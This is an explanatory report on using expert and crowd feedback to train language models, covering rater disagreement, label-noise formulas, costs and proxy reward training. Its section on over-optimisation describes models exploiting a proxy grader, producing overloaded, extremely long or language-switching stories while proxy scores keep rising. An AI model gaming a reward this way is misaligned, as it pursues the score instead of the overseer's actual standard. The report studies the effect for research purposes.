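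These results are compatible with the psychiatrists'. The 2.4% measures only differences in how strict physicians were overall. A physician who was strict about disclaimers and lenient about tone could be average overall, and their differences from colleagues would fall into the 82% that neither the physician nor the criterion explained. A yes-or-no question about one criterion also gives a clinical philosophy less opportunity to affect the answer than a request to rate boundaries out of five.

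### Experts who are harder to imitate

Differences between experts can affect how fast a model seems to learn. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, could predict the exact scores that nine experts had given to business proposals based on patents. Three of the experts worked in language-processing research and six in the IT industry. With no examples to learn from, the model was right 34% of the time for one expert and 2% for another.

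They then trained a separate copy of the model for each expert, using a small number of that expert's scores. Accuracy rose from 2% to 29% for the copy that imitated the second expert but stayed at 34% for the copy that imitated the first. Across all nine experts, accuracy after this training ranged from 22% to 46%. Accuracy also varied widely by question. With another method, which edits a small part of the model, it averaged 36% for a proposal's technical validity but only 4% for its innovativeness.

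Lin and colleagues also tested whether telling the model an expert's stated scoring criteria improved its accuracy. Each expert had filled in a questionnaire about their background and how they assigned scores. When the researchers added the criteria to the background information used for editing, accuracy fell for seven experts, stayed the same for one and rose for one. In the worst case, it fell from 32% to 18%.

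One explanation is that experts rely on judgement they can't fully put into words. Another is that they wrote their criteria after scoring the proposals and may have given neater reasons than the ones they actually used. A third is that a small model makes poor use of written rules. The experiment used only one model and one editing method, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. Its result is still a reason for caution about the psychiatrists' interviews, which also took place after the ratings.

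A model will seem to learn quickly from an expert whose standards already match its own. If a developer tries two panels and keeps the one whose judgements the model learns to predict sooner, the developer may end up with the experts who had the least to correct in the model.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

Lin and colleagues asked experts to rescore some proposals about three months later. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. The researchers don't give the number of proposals, and the percentages could come from as few as eight, so this is weak evidence at best. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a firmer example from medicine, a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies they had called atypical, a borderline diagnosis, and gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

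People can also contradict themselves when the format changes. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 computer science graduate students judged pairs of chatbot replies both by rating each reply separately and by choosing between them. Two students given the same pair made the same choice 59% of the time. A single student's ratings and choices favoured the same reply 60% of the time. Corrected for chance, the students agreed with themselves (kappa 0.50) somewhat more than with each other (kappa 0.40). The students were not experts and were deliberately given no definition of "quality".

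In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some of these answers aren't preferences. They sort answers into four types. A rater may have no opinion and answer only because the task requires it, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. Otherwise, the rater may form a preference on the spot from whatever catches their attention, misread the reply or the task, or express a genuine preference.

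The researchers looked for contradictions in two public datasets of ratings by general annotators. In the first, PRISM, one person gave three identical friendly chatbot replies to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone rated identical content at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as misreadings and one as a genuine but unsettled view. The researchers selected only inconsistent ratings, so these figures don't show that most ratings are non-attitudes.

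The second dataset, PluriHarms, has ratings of how harmful requests are. It includes three pairs of requests with the same meaning but different wording. People's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of raters had given harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the other half. Filtering raters for consistency can therefore make a panel stricter, even though the check appears neutral.

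It isn't clear that the stricter verdicts are better. Someone who rates nearly every item close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the method may partly select people who see harm in almost everything. The researchers acknowledge they haven't shown that removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model. They also found that raters' demographics and politics explained little of their inconsistency, so a developer couldn't easily screen for it in advance.

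Experts may be more consistent than these annotators when a question falls within their training. But training doesn't necessarily give a psychiatrist a settled view on how often a chatbot should mention that it is an AI, a question few had to consider before 2022.

### How to tell error from a difference of principle

A developer can investigate disagreement in four steps. The first and easiest is to record who made each judgement and when. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that preference datasets don't reliably identify the rater, and without that information nobody can check whether each rater judges consistently.

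**Repeat some ratings.** The developer mixes a few old replies into later batches, ideally after enough time for the experts to forget them. If two experts hold the same standards, they should agree with each other about as often as each agrees with their own earlier answers. Suppose two clinicians each repeat their verdict 90% of the time but agree with each other only 75% of the time. Let q be the share of replies on which their settled views match, and assume that slips are random and equally likely in either direction. Then

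$$0.9q + 0.1(1 - q) = 0.75$$

which gives a q of about 0.81. The clinicians' settled views differ on about 19% of replies, and random error accounts for the rest of their disagreement. If each had repeated only 75% of their own verdicts, random error could have explained all of it.

Having experts judge the same items again won't reveal why they consistently disagree. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one person who always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who always takes it to mean comforting can each be perfectly consistent.

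To clarify the question, the developer reads the disputed cases, adds missing context, splits criteria that combine two things, and has the experts judge new replies. If agreement rises, the instructions were probably part of the problem. Kraus and Kroll recommend small pilot studies, practice rounds and short sessions for the same purpose.

They also warn against pursuing agreement too far. They describe a study of television violence whose researchers concentrated on getting coders to agree. The coders did, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*. A developer could get psychiatrists to agree almost perfectly on boundaries by telling them to count the word "AI" in each reply, but it would no longer be learning what the psychiatrists think.

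**The experts can then discuss the remaining cases.** Each records a judgement and a reason before hearing the others. Discussion can resolve a disagreement if, for example, one expert noticed a drug interaction that another missed. Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) studied this process in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, with experts who classified stages of sleep. According to a University of Waterloo summary, the study involved 36 experts and 4,543 cases. The discussions led to significant changes in measurements that matter for treatment, but some disagreements persisted. The experts' backgrounds, the quality of the data and the clarity of the guidelines affected which disagreements they could resolve.

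Experts can also come to agree during discussion because some defer to others. The researchers who worked with the psychiatrists avoided longer calibration partly because they feared measuring conformity. A developer can check for this by having the experts judge similar replies alone a few weeks later. An expert who was persuaded by a fact should keep the new view, while one who only deferred may return to the old one.

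**The developer can interview the experts who still disagree, then test their explanations.** An expert's explanation is more convincing if it predicts new judgements. To test psychiatrist C's explanation, the developer could take 20 replies and add to each a sentence reminding the user that the chatbot is an AI and not a professional. If C's marks for boundaries rise sharply and A's barely move, the two apply different rules. If C's marks stay at 2, the explanation was incomplete.

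For example, the developer could have the two therapists who judged the replies to the parent rate them again, to see whether their choices were stable. The developer could then tell them whether the parent is likely to write again, because a reply that only asks a question is less useful if the parent will never answer it. The therapists might find some common ground by discussing their choices, since the second also wanted to ask the gentler question, only later. A third reply that combined their approaches might satisfy them. If they still disagreed about what should come first, they would probably have different ideas of what therapy is for.

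The last two steps take a lot of expert time, so a developer would probably use them only for the disputes that matter most. The psychiatrists' results suggest starting with suicide, self-harm and psychosis.

### How a few experts can decide the target

A developer would not have predicted from the psychiatrists' CVs alone who would disagree. A's and C's marks differed the most overall, yet both specialised in child and adolescent psychiatry and listed cognitive behavioural therapy, dialectical behaviour therapy and play therapy among their methods. All three had trained in the United States and described their approach as at least partly biopsychosocial, meaning that it considers biological, psychological and social causes together.

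Suppose a developer had hired only one of these psychiatrists and counted a mark of 3 or more for boundaries as acceptable. The developer could truthfully have said that a qualified psychiatrist had reviewed every reply, but the result of training would have depended on which one it hired. With A, nearly all 360 replies would have passed, and training would have left the chatbot's disclaimers unchanged. With C, at least 92% would have failed, and the chatbot would have learned to remind people constantly that it is an AI.

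Hiring all three and taking a majority vote wouldn't have avoided the problem, because A would have passed nearly everything and C would have failed nearly everything, leaving B to decide almost every case. Averaging their marks would have produced a standard somewhere in the middle that none of them had argued for. Some training methods keep experts' judgements separate, but these methods can preserve only the views of people on the panel.

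A short trial before hiring would help the developer see where candidates differ and choose a panel that includes those differences. For example, 15 candidates could each judge the same 40 replies, including some about suicide and some about the chatbot's own role. But the developer could also use the trial to hire only candidates who agree, and the panel's kappa would then be high even if the full group had disagreed.

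## Predicting how many labels training needs

A developer that knows how often its experts make mistakes can estimate how many labels to buy and how close those labels will bring the model to the target. The estimates here use simplified models, which treat each judgement as the right answer plus some error and leave out most of what happens inside a neural network. These estimates are more reliable for comparing panels of experts than for setting a budget.

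### Random flips

Suppose 55% of therapists mean to choose the exploratory reply to the parent whose daughter asked for space. The developer wants enough votes to know which reply the majority prefers. Each therapist has a probability η, the flip rate, of recording the opposite choice by mistake. With a flip rate of 10%, the exploratory reply gets 54% of recorded votes on average. With 30%, it gets 52%. In general, flips multiply any lead over 50% by 1 − 2η.

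The random variation in a vote share shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so a lead half as large takes four times as many votes to detect. For the lead to be twice the typical random variation, the developer needs about 400 votes with no flips, 625 with 10% flips and 2,500 with 30%. For close calls like this one,

$$\text{labels needed} \propto \frac{1}{(1-2\eta)^2}$$

A therapist who flips 30% of their labels must supply four times as many as one who flips 10%. At 45%, the number is 100 times what a perfect labeller would need, and at 50% the labels contain no information. Clear cases, where all therapists would agree if they made no slips, need far fewer labels. For these, the majority vote of three therapists who each flip 10% of the time is right 97% of the time. If each flips 30% of the time, it takes 15 therapists to reach 95%.

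The same factor appears when a model learns a general rule from many cases. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains a theorem by Angluin and Laird, who introduced this model of random flips in 1988. Training picks, from a list of N candidate rules, the one that disagrees least with the labels. If labellers flip 10% of labels, a perfect rule disagrees with 10% of them and a rule that is wrong in 5% of cases disagrees with 14%. Flips narrow the gap between the rules without changing which one is better on average. To find a rule with an error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

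$$m = \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2(1-2\eta)^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

labels. With a million rules, a 5% error and 95% confidence, that is about 21,900 labels at a 10% flip rate and 87,500 at 30%. Later proofs need fewer labels, but choosing the cases cleverly doesn't remove the flip factor. *Revisiting Perceptron* (2017) proves this for rules that separate cases with a flat boundary.

Having an expert rate the same items twice gives an estimate of their flip rate, η. If the expert's slips are independent and equally likely in either direction, the share r of verdicts they repeat is (1 − η)² + η², so (1 − 2η)² = 2r − 1. The number of labels training needs is proportional to 1/(1 − 2η)². Training therefore needs 1.25 times as many labels from an expert who repeats 90% of verdicts as from a perfectly consistent one, twice as many if the expert repeats 75%, and five times as many at 60%.

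Apart from these checks, there is little reason to buy several labels for the same case. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) compares collecting single labels from randomly chosen workers with taking a majority vote on every case. Both methods need a similar total number of labels, but single labeling needs slightly fewer and covers more cases.

### Experiments with noisy preferences

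Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, tested how noise in preference labels affects training with direct preference optimisation. A small model wrote pairs of summaries and chatbot replies. A larger reward model, rather than experts, chose between the outputs in each pair, and its choices were treated as the true preferences. The researchers corrupted between 5% and 50% of these choices, then measured how often the trained model's output beat the starting model's, according to the same reward model.

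Ten more percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the noise rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still helped at 45% noise and did harm at 50%.

The flip formula predicts a similar pattern. A hundred labels are worth 64 perfect ones at a 10% flip rate, 16 at 30%, 4 at 40% and 1 at 45%. If each extra label helps less than the one before, a 10% flip rate does little harm, but raising it to 30% does a lot. The formula doesn't predict the win rates themselves, and the models in the experiment were small even for 2024.

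Gao and colleagues also tried discarding pairs on which the reward model's preference was weak. This helped when label noise was concentrated in close calls, even if it removed more than half the data, but not when flipped labels were spread evenly over all pairs. They used the true reward model to identify the close calls, which a real developer couldn't do. Close calls also include pairs that divide experts on principle, like the replies to the parent. Discarding those pairs may speed up training, but the chatbot then learns nothing from the panel about those questions.

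Another remedy changes the penalty used in training. Flips pull every recorded preference toward 50%, so a true gap of one point between two replies' scores looks like 0.78 when 10% of choices are flips. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) corrects for this by assuming a known flip rate, which developers tune in practice by testing several values. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected penalty as

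$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\eta)\,L_{\text{recorded}} - \eta\,L_{\text{reversed}}}{1-2\eta}$$

where L_recorded is the usual penalty for the recorded choice and L_reversed is the penalty for the opposite choice. With a one-point gap and 10% flips, a correct record gets a penalty of 0.19 and a flipped one gets 1.44. Their average, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.31, exactly what a clean record would get. The correction removes the pull toward 50%, but individual penalties vary more, so the developer still needs extra labels.

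Later experiments made the noise more realistic. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) made some pairs more likely than others to have their labels flipped. Standard direct preference optimisation deteriorated quickly as more labels were flipped, while methods designed for noise deteriorated less. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) flipped labels that recorded which of two preferences was stronger. At a 50% flip rate, both versions of its method produced worse replies, though one kept its accuracy on familiar data.

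*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the flip rate for most annotation at 5–20%, which would multiply the labels needed by 1.2 to 2.8. Gao and colleagues cite 19–37% for crowdworkers, which would multiply them by 2.6 to 15, but they count any departure from a reference standard, such as experts' preferences, as noise. Some of that disagreement may come from different values, which more labels won't average out.

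Many experiments can't detect that difference. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses what it calls a standard protocol, swapping the preferred and rejected replies in a random share of pairs to represent feedback that is "noisy, subjective, or contradictory". Random swaps imitate carelessness fairly well, but they are a poor imitation of psychiatrist C, who gave nearly every reply the same low mark for boundaries.

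Errors that cluster can do more damage than scattered ones, even at a much lower rate. Suppose 1% of conversations need an unusual reply, and a panel mislabels half of them. Then 0.5% of all labels are wrong, but within that 1%, right and wrong labels are equally common. If nothing else distinguishes the correct labels, more data of the same kind won't show which reply is right. Diochnos uses the same reasoning to prove a limit on learning from data that an adversary has corrupted.

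Adding more labels can also fail to help in practice. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that a reward model barely improved when 12 million unchecked preference pairs were added to its initial data, but improved steadily when checked pairs were added. If the errors in the unchecked pairs were purely random, that much data should still have helped somewhat. Systematic errors may partly explain the result, or the extra pairs may have repeated what the model had already learned.

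### Bias and the choice of target

When labels are marks on a scale, mean squared error measures how far the average of n independent labels is likely to be from the target:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \frac{\text{variance}}{n}$$

Bias is the distance between the target and what labellers of that kind would give on average. Variance measures their scatter. Suppose experts have a bias of 0.5 and a variance of 1, while a crowd has a bias of 0.1 and a variance of 9:

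| Labels | Experts' error | Crowd's error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 9.01 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.91 |
| 33 | 0.280 | 0.283 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.251 | 0.019 |

Experts come closer to the target than the crowd up to about 33 labels, and the crowd comes closer after that. The experts' error can't fall below 0.25 however many labels they supply. If an expert label costs nine times as much as a crowd label, the crowd comes closer at any budget, because the average of nine crowd labels has the same variance as one expert label and less bias.

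If the biases were reversed, five experts would beat a crowd of any size, because their error would be 0.21 and the crowd's could never fall below 0.25. This is probably the more realistic case for medical facts, since lay raters tend to miss the same things, such as the danger of the blood thinner.

Changing the target can change which group counts as biased. Suppose physicians think, on average, that a chatbot should advise the man with arthritis with a firmness of 4 out of 5, and patients think it should be 3. The patients have a bias of one point if the target is physicians' opinion, and the physicians do if the target is patients' opinion. More labels can't settle which target to use, because that is a question of values.

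Developers can treat experts' answers as correct by definition, and so assume the experts have no bias, without noticing that they have made this choice. The teams interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) saw experts as the gold standard, though cost kept many from using them regularly. Several participants believed that some of their items were genuinely ambiguous, but they still needed a single correct label for each.

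It can be hard to tell whether a pattern in experts' judgments is a bias, as a study of lawyers shows. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents at three intended levels of quality. When 51 lawyers compared the documents in pairs, they preferred the one intended to be better 66.9% of the time, about 17 percentage points above chance. Those documents also tended to be longer, so the researchers had lawyers judge 300 more pairs with the difference in length reversed. They estimated that roughly 11 of the 17 points, or about 66%, were associated with length.

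Yang and colleagues caution that good legal work may need to be longer because it covers more exceptions, in which case the lawyers who preferred longer answers were partly responding to quality. But if the developer wants quality regardless of length, this preference is a bias the lawyers share, and collecting more comparisons from them would make the model more consistently long-winded.

### Why a hundred similar experts can count as three

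The bias–variance formula assumes that labellers err independently. If their errors have an average correlation of ρ, then the effective panel size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of ρ = 0.3 between experts, ten experts are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones and a hundred are equivalent to 3.3. Adding more experts cannot raise this number above 1/ρ, which is also about 3.3.

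Suppose each therapist's error has two parts, one shared by everyone trained in the same school, with a variance of 0.3, and one personal, with a variance of 0.7. If all n therapists on a panel come from the same school, averaging their labels reduces only the personal part, so the variance of the average is 0.3 + 0.7/n. For ten therapists, this is 0.37, the same as for 2.7 independent ones. With two therapists from each of five schools, the variance would be 0.3/5 + 0.7/10, or 0.13, the same as for 7.7 independent therapists.

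If a hundred therapists on a panel all come from one school, the developer can't see the school's influence in their labels, because they all share it. The developer would see only their personal differences and calculate a typical error of 0.08. Including the school's influence, the typical error is actually 0.55.

The apparent error falls faster when the panel is more uniform. If the school accounts for 0.8 of the variance instead of 0.3, bringing the apparent error down to 0.1 takes 20 therapists instead of 70. The developer would see higher agreement and a model that settled sooner, but the typical real error would be 0.90 instead of 0.56.

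Kohli (2026) measured this effect in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* by asking nine AI models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority answer of 100 human annotators. On the main dataset, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

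Other AI panels gave similar results. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 configurations of AI judges to check product labels and estimated that the 21 together were worth 2.6 independent votes. Errors were more correlated within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34). The correlations among the 13 judges in *RoPoLL* (2026) imply a ceiling of 1.4 to 2.0 independent votes, no matter how many similar judges are added.

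People did better in Kohli's study, where ten human labels per item were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones. But these were general annotators, and their own majority defined the right answer, so a mistake most of them made wouldn't have counted as an error. Labels from ten psychiatrists trained in the same tradition could easily be worth fewer.

### Pooling non-experts

*Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) provided the classic evidence that several non-experts can replace an expert. Ten workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk rated each of 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative it was overall. The researchers measured how closely averages of these ratings matched the ratings of six experts.

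On average, four non-experts matched the experts' ratings as well as a single expert did. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but joy took seven and surprise nine. For fear, even ten reached a correlation of only 0.69, slightly below the single expert's 0.71.

The researchers then trained a simple program on the ratings. For five of the seven scales, one non-expert rating per headline produced a better program than one expert's ratings. Snow and colleagues suggest that each expert had a strong personal slant, while a set of non-expert ratings could mix several people's slants. In a separate task, the workers also caught an expert's mistake, voting nine to one against a reference answer that classed an Egyptian president as the head of a company.

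These were everyday judgements about language, which most adults can make, unlike judgements about drug interactions.

A small amount of expert labelling can make pooled answers more accurate. Snow and colleagues used expert-labelled examples to estimate each worker's error pattern, then gave reliable workers more weight. In the simplest version, a worker with accuracy *a* gets a weight of log(*a*/(1 − *a*)), so someone who is right 90% of the time counts more than five times as much as someone who is right 60% of the time. Their fuller version raised accuracy by 4.0 percentage points on one task and 3.4 on another. This weighting also moves the pooled answers toward the experts' answers, including any bias the experts share.

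Workers may also exaggerate to gain influence. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, design a system that weights workers by how accurate their earlier reports were. They prove that workers do best by reporting honestly and that the average gap between the system's performance and the best worker's shrinks over time. This works for traffic reports because road sensors later show whether they were accurate, but no comparable check exists for how firmly a chatbot should advise a patient.

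### When experts are worth their price

The price of a label varies by a factor of thousands. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), crowdworkers labelled TikTok comments for hate speech at about 8 cents per comment, while GPT-5.2 cost about a tenth of a cent. *Skywork-Reward-V2* puts a preference comparison by a trained annotator at 10 to 70 cents. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* took a median of 1.92 minutes to compare two documents and 4.73 minutes to score one with a rubric. The researchers valued the lawyers' time at $125 or $1,000 an hour, depending on how they recruited them.

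| Labeller and task | Approximate cost per judgement |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, labelling a comment | $0.001 |
| Crowdworker, labelling a comment | $0.08 |
| Trained annotator, comparing two replies | $0.10–$0.70 |
| Lawyer at $125 an hour, comparing two documents | $4 |
| Lawyer at $125 an hour, scoring with a rubric | $10 |
| Lawyer at $1,000 an hour, comparing two documents | $32 |
| Lawyer at $1,000 an hour, scoring with a rubric | $79 |

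Mercor's website lists an average rate of $86 an hour, according to *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can't learn 'human skills'* (Angelo, 2026). At that rate and the lawyers' median speed, a comparison would cost about $2.75 before the broker's fee.

The cheapest label isn't always the best value. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people judged whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers cost 41 cents a label, or 60 cents per correct label, and recruited students cost 69 cents, or 85 cents per correct label. Those figures imply that the crowd was right about 69% of the time and the students 81%. If we treat the task as a choice between two answers with random errors, then by the flip formula, getting as much information as one perfect label provides costs about $3.00 from the crowd and $1.80 from the students. The researchers also had to throw out many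 crowdworkers' answers, which raised the price of a usable crowd label to 93 cents.

A developer can use the same calculation to decide when a lawyer is worth hiring. Suppose the lawyer charges $4 per comparison and gets 10% of close calls wrong, while a general annotator charges 40 cents. If all errors are random, the lawyer is better value only when the annotator gets more than about 37% of close calls wrong. If the lawyer charges $32, that threshold rises to more than 45%. A developer worried only about random error should therefore usually buy more of the cheaper labels.

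The stronger reason to pay experts is that cheap labels may share a bias. A few physicians' labels on the reply that ignores the blood thinner could be more useful than thousands from people who don't know the danger. The developer might save money by having physicians check a sample of lay labels, then paying for more expert judgement only on the kinds of case that lay raters get wrong. Paying physicians to judge how firmly to advise the man about gardening helps only if the developer has chosen physicians' opinion as its target.

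## How much expert feedback has sped up training in experiments

Developers can measure the speed of training in expert judgements, training steps, elapsed time or money. A training step is one update to the model, usually based on a batch of its replies. Elapsed time includes hours that computers sit idle while experts write feedback, and money includes both the experts' pay and the cost of computing.

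A method that needs less feedback can take longer to train a model. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind method that needed fewer than 20,000 preference comparisons to match ordinary training on 200,000. The method updates the model after every 64 comparisons, so 20,000 comparisons make about 313 batches, and each batch has to be finished before the next can start. In the experiment, a program simulated the raters and answered at once. If human experts took a day to return each batch, the training would take about ten months. A developer who collected all 200,000 comparisons in advance could have hundreds of people work in parallel.

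Most experiments report only the saving in judgements, and many of them simulate the experts.

### Training against a stand-in for the expert

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) studied tasks where experts can judge attempts well but not quickly enough to score them all. In one task, the small open model Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word stories on a suggested topic. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for AI alignment research and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. Larger Claude models stood in for human experts, Opus 4.1 for the stories and Opus 4.5 for the plans. These models wrote a detailed critique of each piece, then scored it out of 100.

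The researchers first trained each model directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 of them. The average score rose by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They treated these gains as the most that training could achieve, and rated cheaper methods by the share of the gain they reached, called the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{score after cheaper training} - \text{starting score}}{\text{score after direct training} - \text{starting score}}$$

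For example, a method that added 14 points to the stories would recover 14/39, or about 36%. The maximum depends partly on the researchers' judgment, because they stopped direct training by hand when the model's outputs began to lose variety.

The cheaper methods used a proxy reward. A copy of the model graded the work in place of the expert, in a loop:

1. The expert critiques a sample of the model's latest work.
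2. The researchers use the critiques to improve the proxy.
3. The model trains against the proxy's scores.
4. Training pauses, either when the expert's scores fall or after a fixed number of steps, and the loop starts again with new work.

The researchers improved the proxy by prompting and by fine-tuning. In prompting, they gave it either a rubric that a Claude model had written from ten critiques or a few complete critiques as examples. In fine-tuning, they trained it to write critiques and scores like the expert's.

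| How the proxy learned from the expert | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| It saw the expert's instructions but no critiques | 8% of the gap | 39% |
| Prompting | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgements than direct training | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on fewer critiques | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on more critiques | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with a smaller saving |

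For research plans, prompting did no better than leaving the critiques out. Haiku 4.5 may already have graded well enough that a rubric had little to add. Prompting helped with the stories, but almost all the improvement came in the first round. Most of the expert judgements were used to compare prompts and check progress, and few went into the rubrics.

Fine-tuning the Qwen proxy on a small number of critiques made it agree with the expert less than before, and it took thousands of critiques to produce a clear improvement. A panel that can write only a few hundred might therefore do better to put them into a rubric instead.

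The critiques also had to be kept up to date as the model changed. When the researchers retrained the story model from the start, a proxy given critiques of only the untrained model's stories did not recover the full gap, but proxies also given critiques of later stories did. This supports the usual advice to collect judgements throughout training.

### Why the expert's score eventually falls

In Ye and Benton's training curves, the proxy's score keeps rising, while the expert's score rises at first and then falls, often within a few hundred steps. The Sword Health run showed the same over-optimisation. The turning point differed even between runs that used the same data and different random seeds, so a developer can't know in advance when to stop. The damage was also hard to reverse, so the researchers kept collecting expert checks during training.

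Suppose a proxy scores stories higher for vivid imagery. The first stories are plain, so adding a little imagery improves them by the expert's standards too. Training keeps adding it until every story is overloaded. The proxy's rule hasn't changed, but it is now wrong because it still gives higher scores to the most ornate stories, which the expert marks down.

Ye and Benton give an approximate formula for this. For a small amount of training,

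$$\text{change in expert's average score} \approx \eta \times \text{average of } (R_{\text{expert}} \times A_{\text{proxy}})$$

where η is the size of the update, R is the expert's score for a story, and A is how far the proxy's score for it lies above or below the average for that prompt. Say the proxy puts one story 5 points above average and another 5 points below. If the expert gives them 70 and 60, the average product is (350 − 300)/2, or 25, and training should raise the expert's score. If the expert gives them 60 and 70, the result is −25 and training should lower it.

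The formula is too optimistic in practice. It often predicted gains while the expert's score was falling, perhaps because some failures are sudden. In one run the score dropped sharply around step 700, when the stories became extremely long and began switching languages.

A proxy trained only on the expert's scores was over-optimised within 200 steps in every round, although it had as many judgements as the largest fine-tuning run. Each update brought it back into agreement with the expert, but the agreement then collapsed again. Critiques alone worked much better, recovering about 80% of the gap, as much as critiques and scores together.

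This is probably because a proxy can predict past scores from surface features, such as length, that stop indicating quality once training exploits them. A critique gives a reason for the score, and that reason may still apply to a very different story. But the other proxies also wrote out an assessment before scoring, while the score-only proxy gave its number directly. Some of their advantage may come from that extra reasoning, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

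### Choosing what to ask the expert

Ye and Benton tried to get more from each critique by choosing stories that the proxy scored inconsistently, or stories on which the proxy and the expert disagreed most. Neither method beat choosing at random. However, a small benefit would have been hard to detect, because a rubric could draw on only five to ten critiques, and two rubrics written from the same critiques differed more in quality than the selection methods did on average. They tested selection only with prompting, so it might still help when a proxy learns from thousands of critiques.

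Asghari and colleagues did find a benefit. Their software wrote 16 replies to each prompt, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model predicted which of any two replies the rater would prefer. The software then asked the rater to compare the two replies on which those predictions varied most. When the task was to identify the sentiment of a sentence, for example, it offered a choice between "positive" and "Neutral" rather than between "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", which would have taught it almost nothing.

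Their simulated rater was a reward model that Google had trained on real human feedback. It applied one scale of quality with some randomness, so the experiment included random error but no disagreements of principle. The researchers project that a million comparisons would be as effective as a billion in ordinary training. This projection extends the curve for ordinary training to 5,000 times the 200,000 comparisons they tested.

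### What the savings might be worth in hours

A critique takes longer to write than a score, so a saving in judgements can shrink or disappear when a developer counts hours. Ye and Benton's ratios imply about 150,000 expert scores for direct training on stories. Suppose a human expert needs 5 minutes to read and score a story, or 20 minutes to write a critique as well, and earns Mercor's average of $86 an hour:

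| Method for stories | Gap recovered | Judgements | Expert hours | Experts' pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct training on scores | 100% | 150,000 | 12,500 | $1.1 million |
| Fine-tuning on more critiques | 100% | 50,000 | 16,700 | $1.4 million |
| Fine-tuning on fewer critiques | About 80% | 7,500 | 2,500 | $215,000 |
| Prompting with rubrics | Up to 35% | 3,000 | 250–1,000 | $22,000–$86,000 |

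The range for rubrics is wide because many of those judgements were checks that need only a score. On these assumptions, the method that used a third as many judgements costs more than direct training, and the twentyfold saving falls to fivefold. Closing the last fifth of the gap takes another 42,500 critiques, so a developer with a fixed budget would probably stop at 80%.

The proxy doesn't save many training steps either. At 64 stories a step, direct training on 150,000 stories takes about 2,300 steps, and the smaller fine-tuning run appears to have taken about 2,000. The proxy's grading also takes extra computation. In the story runs that used prompting, it graded each story six times and averaged the results.

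### The claim that 6% of the labels are enough

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, report matching full human annotation with 6–7% of the human effort. They had GPT-4o label every pair of replies in a dataset, then trained a reward model on those labels. They kept GPT-4o's label where the reward model strongly supported it and reversed it where the model strongly contradicted it. People labelled the doubtful pairs in between, and the cycle repeated with a new reward model.

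With human labels for 6% of a set of chatbot conversations, the reward model's accuracy rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. With human labels for 7% of a set of summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. The researchers then used the improved labels to train chatbots and compared them with a common starting model, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. On conversations, these chatbots won 58.1% of comparisons, while chatbots trained with full human labels won 55.7%. On summaries, the figures were 62.3% and 60.2%.

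The researchers took all their labels from two existing public datasets, whose annotators were not experts. They first trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed those that didn't match its predictions, which were 25% of the conversation labels and 20% of the summary labels. They then used the altered labels both as the human answers and as the standard for accuracy.

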